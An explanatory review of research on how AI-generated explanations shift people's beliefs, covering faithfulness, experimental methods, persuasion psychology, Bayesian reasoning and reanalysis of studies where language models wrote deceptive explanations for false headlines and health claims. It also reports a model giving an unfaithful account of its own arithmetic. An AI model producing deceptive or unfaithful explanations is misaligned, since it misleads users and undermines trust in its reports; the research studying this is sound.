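# How AI explanations change what people believe

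## What is an AI explanation, and how is belief change measured?

An AI explanation is text that an AI system gives as a reason to accept a claim or verdict. Suppose a person sees the headline "vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis" and asks an AI assistant whether it is true. The assistant might answer only "This is false", which is a bare verdict. Or it might answer "This is false because vaccine factories produce only a tiny share of the world's greenhouse gases", which includes an explanation and so gives the person a reason to weigh as well as the assistant's word.

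An AI assistant's explanation can be wrong. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical assistant that defends a false headline with technical detail. They call an explanation deceptive when it argues that a false claim is true or that a true claim is false. An explanation can therefore be deceptive without anyone intending it, because a model's ordinary mistakes can produce one.

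### What counts as an explanation

Computer scientists often use the word differently. In explainable AI, an explanation is an account of how a model reached its output, such as which words in the headline mattered and what the network computed from them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense. The sentence about vaccine factories is instead a justification of a claim about the world, and it can be a good one even if nothing resembling it happened inside the model.

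When a user asks an AI assistant why it gave an answer, the reply is another output, which the model generates from a context that already contains the answer. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that this reply gives reasons that would make the answer make sense, not a record of the model's internal activity. Barez and colleagues describe an example from earlier research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. To add 36 and 59, the model partly relied on something like a lookup table (a number near 36 plus a number near 60). When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, a valid method that leaves out part of what the model did.

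A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer, which some products show to users in full or in summary. Given a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, a model might first write out how it calculates the third side, 13 cm, and then add the sides to get a perimeter of 30 cm. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud, because the intermediate steps feed back into the reasoning. A justification written after the answer plays no part in producing it. However, a trace can still omit what actually led the model to its answer.

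### Convincing, true, valid, faithful

One short explanation, loosely adapted from the scenario Danry and colleagues describe, is "This is true because vaccine makers use freeze-drying and chromatography, and both processes consume energy."

The premises are true: both processes are real, vaccine makers use them, and they consume energy. The conclusion is false, and it also doesn't follow from the premises, because many things consume energy without being the leading cause of anything. An explanation has logical validity when its conclusion must be true if its premises are, so this one is not logically valid. It may still have plausibility, meaning that it seems convincing to a reader, whether or not it is true. A reader who doesn't know the word "chromatography" could well find it plausible.

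Repairing an explanation's logic can easily make its facts worse. "This is true because vaccine factories emit more greenhouse gas than every other source combined" supports its conclusion well enough, but the premise is false. A correct verdict can also come with a false reason, as in "This is false because vaccine factories emit no greenhouse gas at all." A reader has to check both the facts and the logic to catch these false premises and the broken step in the freeze-drying example.

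Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the process that produced the system's answer. The freeze-drying sentence doesn't show whether it is faithful, because the model could have written the same words whether it reasoned from energy use to emissions to "true" or relied on some association from its training text and produced the sentence afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They conclude that when researchers ask people to rate explanations, they are measuring plausibility.

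An explanation can be useful even if it is wholly unfaithful, meaning that it has nothing to do with how the system decided. Their example is an invented system that highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would find the sensible-looking highlights more convincing and would make better decisions as a result.

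How strict to be about faithfulness is a live dispute. Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a reasoning trace:

- **Causal relevance.** Changing a step should be able to change the answer.
- **Causal dependence.** The answer should really come from the stated steps.
- **Completeness.** The trace should disclose every critical cause.
- **Soundness.** The steps should meet proper standards of reasoning, such as logical correctness. (They grant that this one is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly.)

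*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that any explanation in ordinary language compresses what it describes, so a trace that omits some influence may be incomplete without being unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued for judging faithfulness by degree instead of with a yes-or-no test, which seems a sensible way to handle the objection. The degree is still hard to measure because researchers can't observe the process being explained directly and have to use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validation as an open problem.

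When a person is judging a single headline, though, the explanation's faithfulness matters little. The person's belief changes because the explanation is plausible, and whether that change is an improvement depends on whether the verdict is true. Faithfulness starts to matter when the person decides whether to rely on the same system again.

### How the experiments work

In the usual experiment, a participant rates a claim, sees a message from an AI and rates the claim again. Belief change is the difference between the two ratings. Danry and colleagues used a slider from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). The second slider started at the participant's first answer, so leaving it in place recorded no change. In studies of persuasion, the message is often a whole conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025)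 had British adults report their agreement with political statements before and after two to ten turns of chat with a model.

Comparing people's ratings before and after a message is not enough to measure its effect, because people also change their ratings on second thoughts or through carelessness. Researchers therefore randomly assign participants to different messages and compare the groups. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between groups to the messages, plus some noise. If people who saw an explanation moved 0.6 points and people who saw no message moved 0.1, the estimated effect is 0.5 points.

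The meaning of that effect depends on what the comparison group saw. If it saw only the AI's verdict, both groups know what the AI concluded, and the difference comes from the added text, including its length and tone as well as its argument. Some studies of persuasive chatbots have the comparison group chat with an AI too. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), that group talked about a neutral, non-political topic, which removes the effect of merely spending several minutes with a chatbot. Comparing a conversation with a written message shows what the back-and-forth adds. In the 2025 study, conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

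None of these designs shows whether it matters that the source is an AI. To test that, researchers have to show everyone the same text and tell some people that an AI wrote it and others that a human did. The difference between the two groups measures perceived authority, the weight people give a message because of what they think its source is. Danry and colleagues tested only AI explanations, and they leave open whether their results would apply to human-written ones.

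Studies also differ in how they measure belief change. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) used a scale from 0 to 100 on which nobody could choose 50. It counted a belief switch when a person crossed the midpoint, and defined a belief shift as the distance moved toward the AI's position, which is negative if the person moved away. If the AI answers "false", someone who goes from 90 to 60 has shifted by 30 without switching, while someone who goes from 55 to 45 has switched with a shift of only 10. A study that counts only switches would miss the larger movement. Some analyses drop the sign and count any movement, so they don't distinguish people who move away from the AI's answer from those who move toward it.

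### Belief change and discernment

A shift in belief toward the AI's view is good or bad depending on whether the AI is right. Researchers account for this by measuring discernment, which is the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones.

In an invented example on the 1 to 5 scale, people rate true headlines at 3.4 on average and false headlines at 2.6 before any AI message, so discernment is 0.8. One system is always correct and another is always wrong, and each moves ratings 0.6 points toward its verdict.

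| | Before | After the always-correct system | After the always-wrong system |
|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| False headlines | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Discernment | 0.8 | 2.0 | −0.4 |

The two systems are equally persuasive, but one makes people much better at telling true from false, while the other leads them to rate false headlines above true ones.

Real systems fall in between. If a system judges a proportion *p* of both true and false headlines correctly, and always moves ratings 0.6 towards its answer, discernment ends up at 0.8 + 1.2 × (2*p* − 1). At 90% accuracy that is 1.76. At 50% it is 0.8, its starting value, even though every rating has moved. A system that answers "false" to everything makes people more sceptical but also leaves discernment at 0.8, because it lowers the average ratings of true and false headlines equally, by 0.6.

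All this assumes that right and wrong messages shift beliefs equally. If the wrong ones shift beliefs twice as much, a system has to be right two-thirds of the time just to leave discernment unchanged. A single figure for "persuasiveness" hides that difference.

### What the ratings can miss

Asking people the same question twice might distort the second answer. The first rating could direct their thoughts, make them want to look consistent or give away the purpose of the study. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, ran six experiments and found a large gain in precision and no such bias. They estimate that an effect that takes about 1,000 people to detect with one rating takes between 200 and 600 with two. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research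 Applications*, found a bias in a bigger test with 13,163 Americans. They ran six experiments in three samples each, and in 16 of the 18 cases the effect was smaller when people answered twice. The researchers still recommend asking twice for most purposes, because the shrinkage is usually slight. None of these experiments involved AI messages, but if the same bias applies there, before-and-after studies of AI explanations somewhat understate the effects.

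Participants may also guess what answer the researchers want and give it. This worry seems natural here because an AI verdict suggests an expected answer, but the general evidence is reassuring. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) told some of their more than 12,000 participants what the experimenters hoped to find, and the results did not change. Even paying participants to give the expected answers had no consistent effect. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the later work in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and judge the likely impact to be limited. Comparing an explanation with a bare verdict reduces the risk somewhat further, because both groups get the same hint about the "right" answer.

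Attention is harder to deal with, because someone paid to read an explanation probably reads more of it than someone scrolling past it on a phone. Danry et al. and Wu et al. both recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and Jordan et al. found that the median Prolific participant in their sample took 30 surveys a month. Hackenburg et al. raise the same problem about their own persuasion experiments. It may be somewhat less serious than it sounds, since people in their 2025 study could stop after two turns without losing their fee and stayed for seven on average.

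A change in people's ratings also doesn't necessarily mean a change in their behaviour. In the 2026 petition study, with 14,779 British participants, conversations with an AI made people more likely to sign real petitions, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between attitude change and signing was 0.05, which is close to zero, although a moderate link could have been missed with so few data points.

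Ratings taken minutes after a message are also weak evidence of what people will believe a month later. In the 2025 persuasion study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports steeper decay, with about 14% of the AI's effect on attitudes left when the researchers contacted participants again.

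Finally, people's own reports are weak evidence of how much an AI influenced them. Jordan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which many participants whose answers had changed said that their opinions had not. Wu and colleagues asked people after each message how much it had influenced them. Neutral and highly confident messages scored 63 and 62 out of 100, but only the neutral ones made people clearly more likely to switch sides than hedged messages did. Participants also misidentified the AI's position in about 10% of trials, which accounts for some of the apparent defiance. They moved against its actual position in 19.3% of trials, but against the position they thought it had taken in only 12.2%. Questions about trust in AI have a similar weakness. Danry and colleagues asked about trust after participants had seen all the headlines, so the answers may partly reflect how the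 AI had just performed.

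## Why would a reason make a claim more believable?

People are poor judges of what influenced them, so psychologists usually test the effect of a reason by giving one to some people but not others and comparing how they respond. The best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), studied 120 adults who were about to use a photocopier at a university in New York. An experimenter with either 5 or 20 pages asked to go first. Some people heard no reason, some heard a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and others heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which is true of anybody who wants a copier. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the person at the machine, and as large if the experimenter had more.

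| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to a favour when they are given a reason, without considering the reason's content. When the favour is more demanding, they do consider it, and a reason that explains nothing no longer makes them more likely to agree.

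Each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people, so the jump from 60% to 93% is the difference between 9 people and 14. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that the empty reason raised compliance by 33 percentage points more for small favours than for large ones, with a standard error of 19, which is too noisy to rely on. He also complains that popular retellings leave out the large favours and treat "because" as a magic word.

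Later attempts to repeat the experiment produced mixed results. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three studies at copying machines, and the two that used the original requests did not reproduce the original result. She found that the kind of reason mattered: people agreed less often to "because I don't want to wait" than to "because I feel really sick". Someone following a script should not have noticed the difference. Langer and her co-authors replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Key and colleagues did reproduce the effect in 2009. Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, put the effect in that study at 0.67 standard deviations, which is large, but note that Key's team excluded 34 of 163 participants. Benassi et al. (1993), in *The Mindfulness of Ostensibly Thoughtless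 Action*, also found the original pattern of compliance but argue that compliance is a bad measure of mindlessness. A person can think about a small request and decide to agree to it.

Heino and colleagues tested the idea by texting 280 Finnish students a daily reminder to wear an activity monitor. Half of the students got reminders that began with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". That half wore the monitor for a median of 4,808 minutes, compared with 4,909 for the others. All of the students had already agreed to wear it, so giving a reason may have had little further effect.

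At most, then, an empty reason sometimes helps when a request is easy to grant. This doesn't show that it changes beliefs, because someone can step aside at a copier without changing their mind about anything. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) came a little closer to testing belief by measuring trust in a program that recommended food. People reported about as much trust with empty explanations as with real ones, but the study had only 30 people in three groups, so it could easily have missed a difference.

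### Two routes to persuasion

Langer's contrast between habit and attention resembles a broader theory from the same period. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message Cues in Persuasion*, distinguished people who examine a message's arguments from people who apply rules of thumb such as "experts are usually right". Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, similarly distinguished a "central" route from a "peripheral" one. In both theories, people weigh arguments when they are motivated and have the ability to do so, such as enough knowledge and time. Otherwise they rely on cues such as the length of the message or who sent it.

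Petty and Cacioppo tested how the number and quality of arguments affect agreement in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984). Students read three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak, for a compulsory final exam. Those who would not have to take the exam agreed more after nine arguments than after three, even when the arguments were weak. Among students who might have to take it, extra arguments increased agreement only if they were strong.

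An AI explanation can persuade through both its reasoning and how competent it sounds. The freeze-drying argument about vaccines should fail with a reader who knows some chemistry and cares about the answer, but it may persuade a hurried reader because it sounds technical and comes from a system that seems knowledgeable. Danry and colleagues cite research suggesting that users may form a general impression of an AI's competence instead of analysing each explanation it gives.

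Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, object that the two routes may be one. An expert's endorsement is also evidence. In many of the classic experiments, the cues were short and easy to take in while the arguments were long and hard, so people with little motivation would have used whatever evidence was easiest to process. That seems right, because treating a source's track record as evidence takes some thought.

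Appeals to authority don't reliably help, though. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, scored the messages in 32 conversations with GPT-5 for logic, emotion and authority. Messages that relied on authority were associated with less belief change, as they were in an older set of 750 debates. This is only a correlation, and the model may have appealed to authority when it was already failing to persuade.

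### Explanation and confidence

A reason might also work by getting people to imagine that the claim is true. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed experiments in which people became more confident in a possibility after explaining or imagining it. He argues that they temporarily assume it is true and neglect the alternatives while they check how well it fits the evidence. Someone who tries to explain how vaccine production could drive climate change will think of factories and refrigerated lorries, and probably not of power stations or cattle.

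People in those experiments produced the explanations themselves, whereas an AI's user receives one. Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, tested explanations that people received. One of the five claims they used was that the Black Death ended mostly through quarantines. The explanation was that people avoided the infected and stayed at home, and the rich fled to the country. This describes what people did but offers hardly any evidence that it ended the plague. Still, across the five claims, average confidence was 70 out of 100 with an explanation and 59 without.

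The explanation also improved people's opinion of whoever gave it. When Tešić and Hahn put the claims into a dialogue, people rated the speaker's reliability at 58 with an explanation and 45 without. Statistically, this increase accounted for about 90% of the explanation's effect on confidence in the claim. That figure is weak evidence about cause because it comes from 52 people who gave both ratings, but confidence and perceived reliability also rose when separate groups rated them.

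In their largest experiment, with 959 people, an explanation raised confidence by 11 points when the speaker was a layperson and by 5 when the speaker was an expert. If people already regard an AI as an expert, its explanations may therefore add little to their confidence in its verdicts. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) raises the concern that if a model gains trust through facile explanations, people may ask for fewer explanations later.

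Explanations can also reduce trust. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a paper on software agents that explain their own choices, full explanations led to lower trust than no explanation. The researchers suspect that the explanations were too long or complex.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

An explanation can keep people confident in a claim even after they learn that the evidence for it was false. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave Stanford students two case files, one about a successful firefighter and one about an unsuccessful one. Half of the students read that the firefighter who preferred risky choices was the successful one, and the rest read that the cautious one was. The researchers then told some of the students that the files were made up.

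In the second experiment, students predicted how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky answer on new test questions. Among students who still believed the files, the two halves differed by 81 percentage points. After students learned the truth, the difference should have been about zero, but it was 36 points among those who hadn't written an explanation of the pattern and 68 points among those who had written one beforehand. Each group had only ten students, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, but the other two measures pointed in the same direction.

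Anderson and colleagues think an explanation can sustain a belief without the evidence that prompted it. Once a student has pictured a brave firefighter saving people while a timid one stands by, the picture keeps making it seem plausible that risk-takers do better, with or without the files. Anderson and New, in *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance*, similarly propose that a belief depends on which causal arguments come to mind most easily. Relying on such arguments can be reasonable, since a made-up case might draw someone's attention to a real mechanism. But students who had read opposite files ended up with opposite beliefs, so some of them must have been wrong.

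The worry with AI explanations is that after a correction, people will stop believing the false fact but still believe the explanation for it. However, the students again wrote their own explanations, so we can't conclude that explanations they had only read would persist as well.

People may also think they have understood an explanation when they haven't. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zips and flush toilets. People rated their understanding lower after trying to write out, step by step, how these things worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. A fluent paragraph from a chatbot could plausibly produce the same illusion, although their experiments dealt with what people thought they already knew.

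This is compatible with Koehler's finding, even though writing an explanation raises confidence in one case and lowers it in the other, because the ratings measure different things. Someone who fails to explain a zip learns that they don't understand zips, but has no reason to doubt that zips work.

### Are people gullible?

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people can't be easy to fool. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would benefit from lying, and listeners would eventually do better to ignore them. Communication has survived, so people presumably have ways to filter what they hear. They consider whether the source is competent and honest, and whether the message fits with what they already believe.

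On this view, reasons exist largely to convince sceptics, because a speaker you don't trust can still show you that a conclusion follows from things you accept. That fits Tešić and Hahn's finding that explanations increased belief in claims made by laypeople more than in claims made by experts, whom listeners were already more inclined to believe.

Mercier goes further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people are more often too stubborn than too credulous. He, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues found evidence that people scrutinise reasons in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). They had people solve reasoning problems and justify their answers, then showed them one of their own justifications as if it were someone else's. Of those who didn't notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when the answer was wrong.

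Moore and colleagues' conversations also offer some support. About half of the participants barely changed their views when GPT-5 argued against their position. The rest changed their views a lot early on, then partly reverted. Those who barely changed may have been vigilant, but they may equally have been stubborn or bored.

This protection may not carry over fully to AI, for two reasons. First, the evolutionary argument is about speakers who suffer when listeners catch them lying, and a chatbot doesn't suffer in that way. Second, people can check a message against what they know only if they know something about the subject. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) reviews earlier research which found that plausible advice can lead people to trust incorrect information, especially when they lack prior knowledge.

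### How much should a reason count?

Whether people are too easily persuaded depends on how far a reason ought to move them. Bayes' rule gives an answer:

odds after hearing the reason = odds before × (chance of hearing it if the claim is true ÷ chance of hearing it if the claim is false)

Hearing a reason for a claim can be good evidence that the claim is true, even if you don't understand the reason, because plausible reasons are harder to find for false claims. Suppose you think a claim is as likely to be true as false, and you ask a friend who knows the subject. She can find a plausible reason for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Out of 100 true and 100 false claims, she would give you a reason for 90 true ones and 30 false ones. So when she gives you one, the claim has a 90 in 120 chance of being true, or 75%.

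Suppose you ask a language model that can write a plausible reason for 90% of true claims and 85% of false ones. The same calculation gives 90 in 175, or about 51%. Because the model can defend false claims almost as often as true ones, its reason should raise your confidence by only about one percentage point instead of 25, even if it matches your friend's word for word.

The remaining evidence is the reason's content, to the extent that you can check it. Suppose the model's reason rests on a statement you can look up, and such statements are correct in 80% of its reasons for true claims and 20% of its reasons for false ones. If you find that the statement is correct, the claim's chance of being true rises to 81%.

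The model's verdict is also evidence. If the model is right 90% of the time when it calls a claim true, you should be 90% confident in the claim from the verdict alone. Adding an unchecked reason with the same 90-to-85 ratio should raise your confidence only to about 90.5%. So even people who are right to believe an accurate system can be wrong to find its verdicts much more convincing when they come with unchecked explanations.

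By this standard, it is hard to say whether the people in Tešić and Hahn's experiments overreacted. With a lay speaker, average confidence rose from 49 to about 60, which is roughly the increase Bayes' rule gives if hearing an explanation is 1.6 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. That ratio could be quite reasonable for a human speaker. People who apply it to a language model would be misjudging the source rather than failing to think.

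### Where the accounts disagree

An explanation such as "This is false because it isn't true" has the form of a reason but no content, so it offers a simple test of which one people respond to. If they respond to form, it should persuade them more than a verdict alone, at least when they aren't paying attention. If they judge the content, it should add nothing, and it may do harm by suggesting that there was no better reason. In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues' *My, my, how can I resist you?*, people guessed which Eurovision songs had won, and bogus explanations made fewer of them follow the AI, which favours the second view.

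The accounts also differ on how reading a false explanation closely affects belief. According to the two-route models and the vigilance account, a careful reader is more likely to spot the flaw. Under Koehler's account, careful reading could make people who don't know enough to spot the flaw more likely to believe the claim, because they spend longer imagining that it is true.

Another test is to show people that the system can argue equally well for either side. A Bayesian reader would then stop treating the existence of a reason as evidence and consider only the reason's content, while a reader who relies on length or technical language would be as persuaded as before. Telling people that the source is an AI is a cruder version of this test, because the label may also change how accurate they expect the answer to be.

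Finally, researchers could retract the facts in an explanation and see what people still believe. Under Bayes' rule, belief should return to its original level unless the explanation reminded people of other evidence. Anderson and colleagues' results suggest that some of the change would remain. In their first experiment, beliefs persisted most among students who had written down a general cause instead of restating the case files. An AI explanation that describes a mechanism should therefore still affect belief more after a retraction than one that only cites a statistic.

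## Does an explanation change belief more than a bare verdict?

An explanation usually changes beliefs more than a bare verdict does, but most of the change comes from the verdict. The extra effect of the reasons ranges from none for trivia to large for some health claims.

### Health statements

In *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), Sergeeva and colleagues asked 300 Americans to rate ten health statements from −10 (certainly incorrect) to 10 (certainly correct). Participants then read feedback from what they thought was an AI fact-checker and rated each statement again. The feedback was right for five statements and wrong for the other five. One group got only a verdict. A second group also got a plausible explanation, which the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. A third got an implausible explanation, which could be vague, off the subject or an argument for a different conclusion.

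One false statement that the AI called true was that you can sober up by taking a shower. The plausible explanation was that alcohol dehydrates you, a shower hydrates your skin, and you could also drink water in the shower. In the implausible explanation, the AI recommended soda.

| | Bare verdict | Implausible explanation | Plausible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved toward the AI (shower) | 53% | 40.7% | 73.2% |
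| Switched sides (shower) | 28% | 18.4% | 36% |
| Moved toward the AI (average of all ten) | 57.5% | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| Switched sides (average of all ten) | 24% | 25% | 35% |

The shower argument is weak, but it persuaded more people than the verdict alone. The soda explanation did worse than the verdict alone, though with about 100 people per group that difference could easily be chance. Over all ten statements, implausible explanations were about as persuasive as bare verdicts, and plausible ones were more persuasive. So people responded to the content of the explanation and not just its presence, unlike some of the people in Langer's copier study.

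The effect of an explanation varied by claim. A plausible explanation raised the share of people who moved toward the AI's verdict from 66% to 89% for the false claim that coughing can stop a heart attack. It made no difference for the claim that low-fat foods are always healthier, which the AI correctly called false.

Sergeeva and colleagues conclude that getting any advice matters much more than the quality of the explanation. That is true of the number of people who moved toward the AI, which plausible explanations raised by about a fifth, but less true of how far they moved. When the published regression results are averaged over the ten statements, people moved 2.7 points toward the AI after a bare verdict, 2.8 after an implausible explanation and 4.6 after a plausible one, so a plausible explanation increased the verdict's effect by almost three-quarters.

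The extra distance was enough to change what most people believed. Before any feedback, the majority was right about three of the five statements that the AI got wrong. Bare verdicts left all three majorities intact, implausible explanations reversed one, and plausible explanations reversed all three. (In their discussion, the researchers write as if wrong advice reversed every correct majority, but that happened only in the plausible group.)

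People's trust in the system only weakly predicted how much it changed their beliefs. The correlation between trust and belief change averaged about 0.30 after bare verdicts and 0.16 after plausible explanations. Sergeeva and colleagues suggest that people without a good reason rely on the system's reputation, while people given one judge that reason on its merits. Complaints were also a poor guide to influence. In the group given implausible explanations, 42% of participants criticised the quality of the advice, yet more than half of the group moved toward it on eight of the ten statements.

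The experiment's main weakness is that everyone got advice, so we can't tell how many of the 57.5% would have changed their ratings without it. The comparison between the three groups is still sound, but the verdict itself probably changed somewhat fewer people's ratings than the table suggests.

### News headlines

Danry and colleagues had 589 Americans rate 20 headlines each, before and after feedback from an AI. About half got bare verdicts, and the rest got verdicts with explanations from GPT-3, a language model far weaker than current ones. The researchers had GPT-3 argue both for and against every headline, so each participant saw a mixture of right and wrong feedback. One false headline claimed that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and delete it. The deceptive explanation was that Musk, a billionaire who made his fortune in the tech industry, had offered to buy Facebook.

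In the study by Danry and colleagues, a wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on a scale from 1 to 5 and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.01 points (0.71 − 1.72 = −1.01). The paper reports −1.72 for true headlines, but this is an interaction term from a regression, equal to the wrong verdict's effect on true headlines minus its effect on false ones. The figures it reports for what explanations added, 0.32 for false headlines and −0.72 for true ones, are differences of the same kind.

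Adding up the terms gives the average final rating in each condition:

| | Right verdict, bare | Right verdict, explained | Wrong verdict, bare | Wrong verdict, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| Discernment | 1.94 | 2.16 | 0.22 | −0.28 |

An explanation made a wrong verdict 0.25 points more misleading, whether the headline was true or false. It strengthened right verdicts less, by 0.15 points for true headlines and 0.07 points for false ones. The 0.07-point effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

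Even a quarter of a point matters here because wrong verdicts alone had already removed most of people's discernment. People still rated true headlines slightly above false ones after a bare wrong verdict, but rated the false ones higher when the wrong verdict came with an explanation.

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI Systems* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, reports 1,192 participants rather than 589 because it also counts about 600 people who rated trivia statements instead of headlines. The results for headlines are the same in both versions.

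For trivia, nearly all of the change in belief came from the verdict. A wrong bare verdict raised belief in false statements by 1.19 points, and adding an explanation did not raise it further. For true statements, a wrong bare verdict lowered belief by 1.38 points. Adding an explanation lowered it by about 0.2 points more, which could be chance.

Danry and colleagues suspect that people have less at stake in trivia and so don't need reasons to change their minds. That seems plausible, but the trivia items may also have been flawed. The 2024 version lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement. Flight recorders are orange, so the supposedly deceptive explanation, which describes the orange paint, is correct.

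### Bad arguments and knowledgeable readers

Some of the deceptive explanations for headlines had better logic than others. Danry and colleagues classed the one about Musk as logically valid, because if he had offered to buy Facebook, at least the first half of the headline would be true. Another false headline was that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". Its deceptive explanation described a bus tour in support of abortion, which doesn't show that anyone announced an event by that name.

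Danry and colleagues found that invalid explanations were less effective than valid ones at making people believe false headlines, with a reported effect of −0.35 points. Adding the effects as before gives an average rating of 2.35 after an invalid deceptive explanation, compared with 2.39 after a bare wrong verdict. The invalid explanations thus seem to have added nothing to the verdict's effect, much like the implausible explanations in the health experiment. For true headlines, validity made no clear difference.

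This result is less secure than the main one. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid arguments were about different headlines. One of the invalid arguments defended an absurd tabloid story about the Obamas divorcing, which many people would have rejected whatever the argument. According to the text, the analysis should cover only the ratings with explanations, but it seems to include people who saw none, because its 11,780 ratings are the total for the whole headline experiment.

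Danry and colleagues also looked for kinds of people who might resist deceptive explanations. Bare wrong verdicts misled participants more if they reported more trust in the AI, raising their ratings of false headlines by about a third of a point for each standard deviation of trust. The pattern was similar with explanations, so the added effect of explanations didn't depend on trust. This only partly matches the health experiment, in which plausible explanations weakened the link between trust and belief change.

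Cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a tempting answer before accepting it, didn't clearly protect people either. Danry and colleagues measured it with three puzzles, a fairly crude test, and found no significant link between people's scores and how much incorrect feedback misled them.

Feeling knowledgeable about a false headline helped people doubt it after a bare wrong verdict, but mostly stopped helping after a deceptive explanation. After the bare verdict, people who rated their knowledge one standard deviation higher believed false headlines 0.16 points less. After a deceptive explanation, they believed them only 0.05 points less. They were still no more likely than others to believe false headlines, so the regression supports a weaker claim than the researchers' suggestion that people who consider themselves knowledgeable might be more susceptible to deceptive explanations.

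Participants also rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback. A deceptive explanation may have made some of them feel well informed about a topic they knew little about, as in Rozenblit and Keil's illusion of explanatory depth.

### Did the deceptive explanations persuade more than the honest ones?

The title of a 2025 paper by Danry and colleagues makes the stronger claim that deceptive explanations change people's beliefs more often than honest ones. The researchers measured the absolute difference between each person's first and second ratings. For false headlines, the average difference was 0.39 points after an honest explanation and 0.68 after a deceptive one. For true headlines, the averages were 0.54 and 0.94.

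The researchers did not preregister this comparison, meaning they hadn't committed to it before they saw the data. They suggest that deceptive explanations benefit from novelty and emotion, as fake news does. A simpler explanation may be that honest feedback often agreed with people and left them little to change, because most already rated false headlines low and true headlines high.

Subtracting the average change from the final ratings, both as published, gives rough estimates of people's starting ratings, about 2.0 for false headlines and 3.3 for true ones. An honest explanation of a false headline could therefore lower its rating by at most about 1 point, while a deceptive one could raise it by up to about 3.

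| | Honest explanation | Deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 0.39 of 1.0 points available (39%) | 0.68 of 3.0 (23%) |
| True headlines | 0.54 of 1.7 (32%) | 0.94 of 2.3 (41%) |

For false headlines, the difference in how far ratings could move is enough to explain why deceptive explanations changed belief more than honest ones, and the honest explanations look more persuasive after adjusting for it. For true headlines, deceptive explanations still changed belief more, but so did wrong verdicts given without an explanation. If the bare-verdict group started from the same ratings, which random assignment makes likely, wrong verdicts moved ratings of true headlines by about 0.7 points and right ones by about 0.3. Most of the difference for true headlines therefore appeared even without an explanation.

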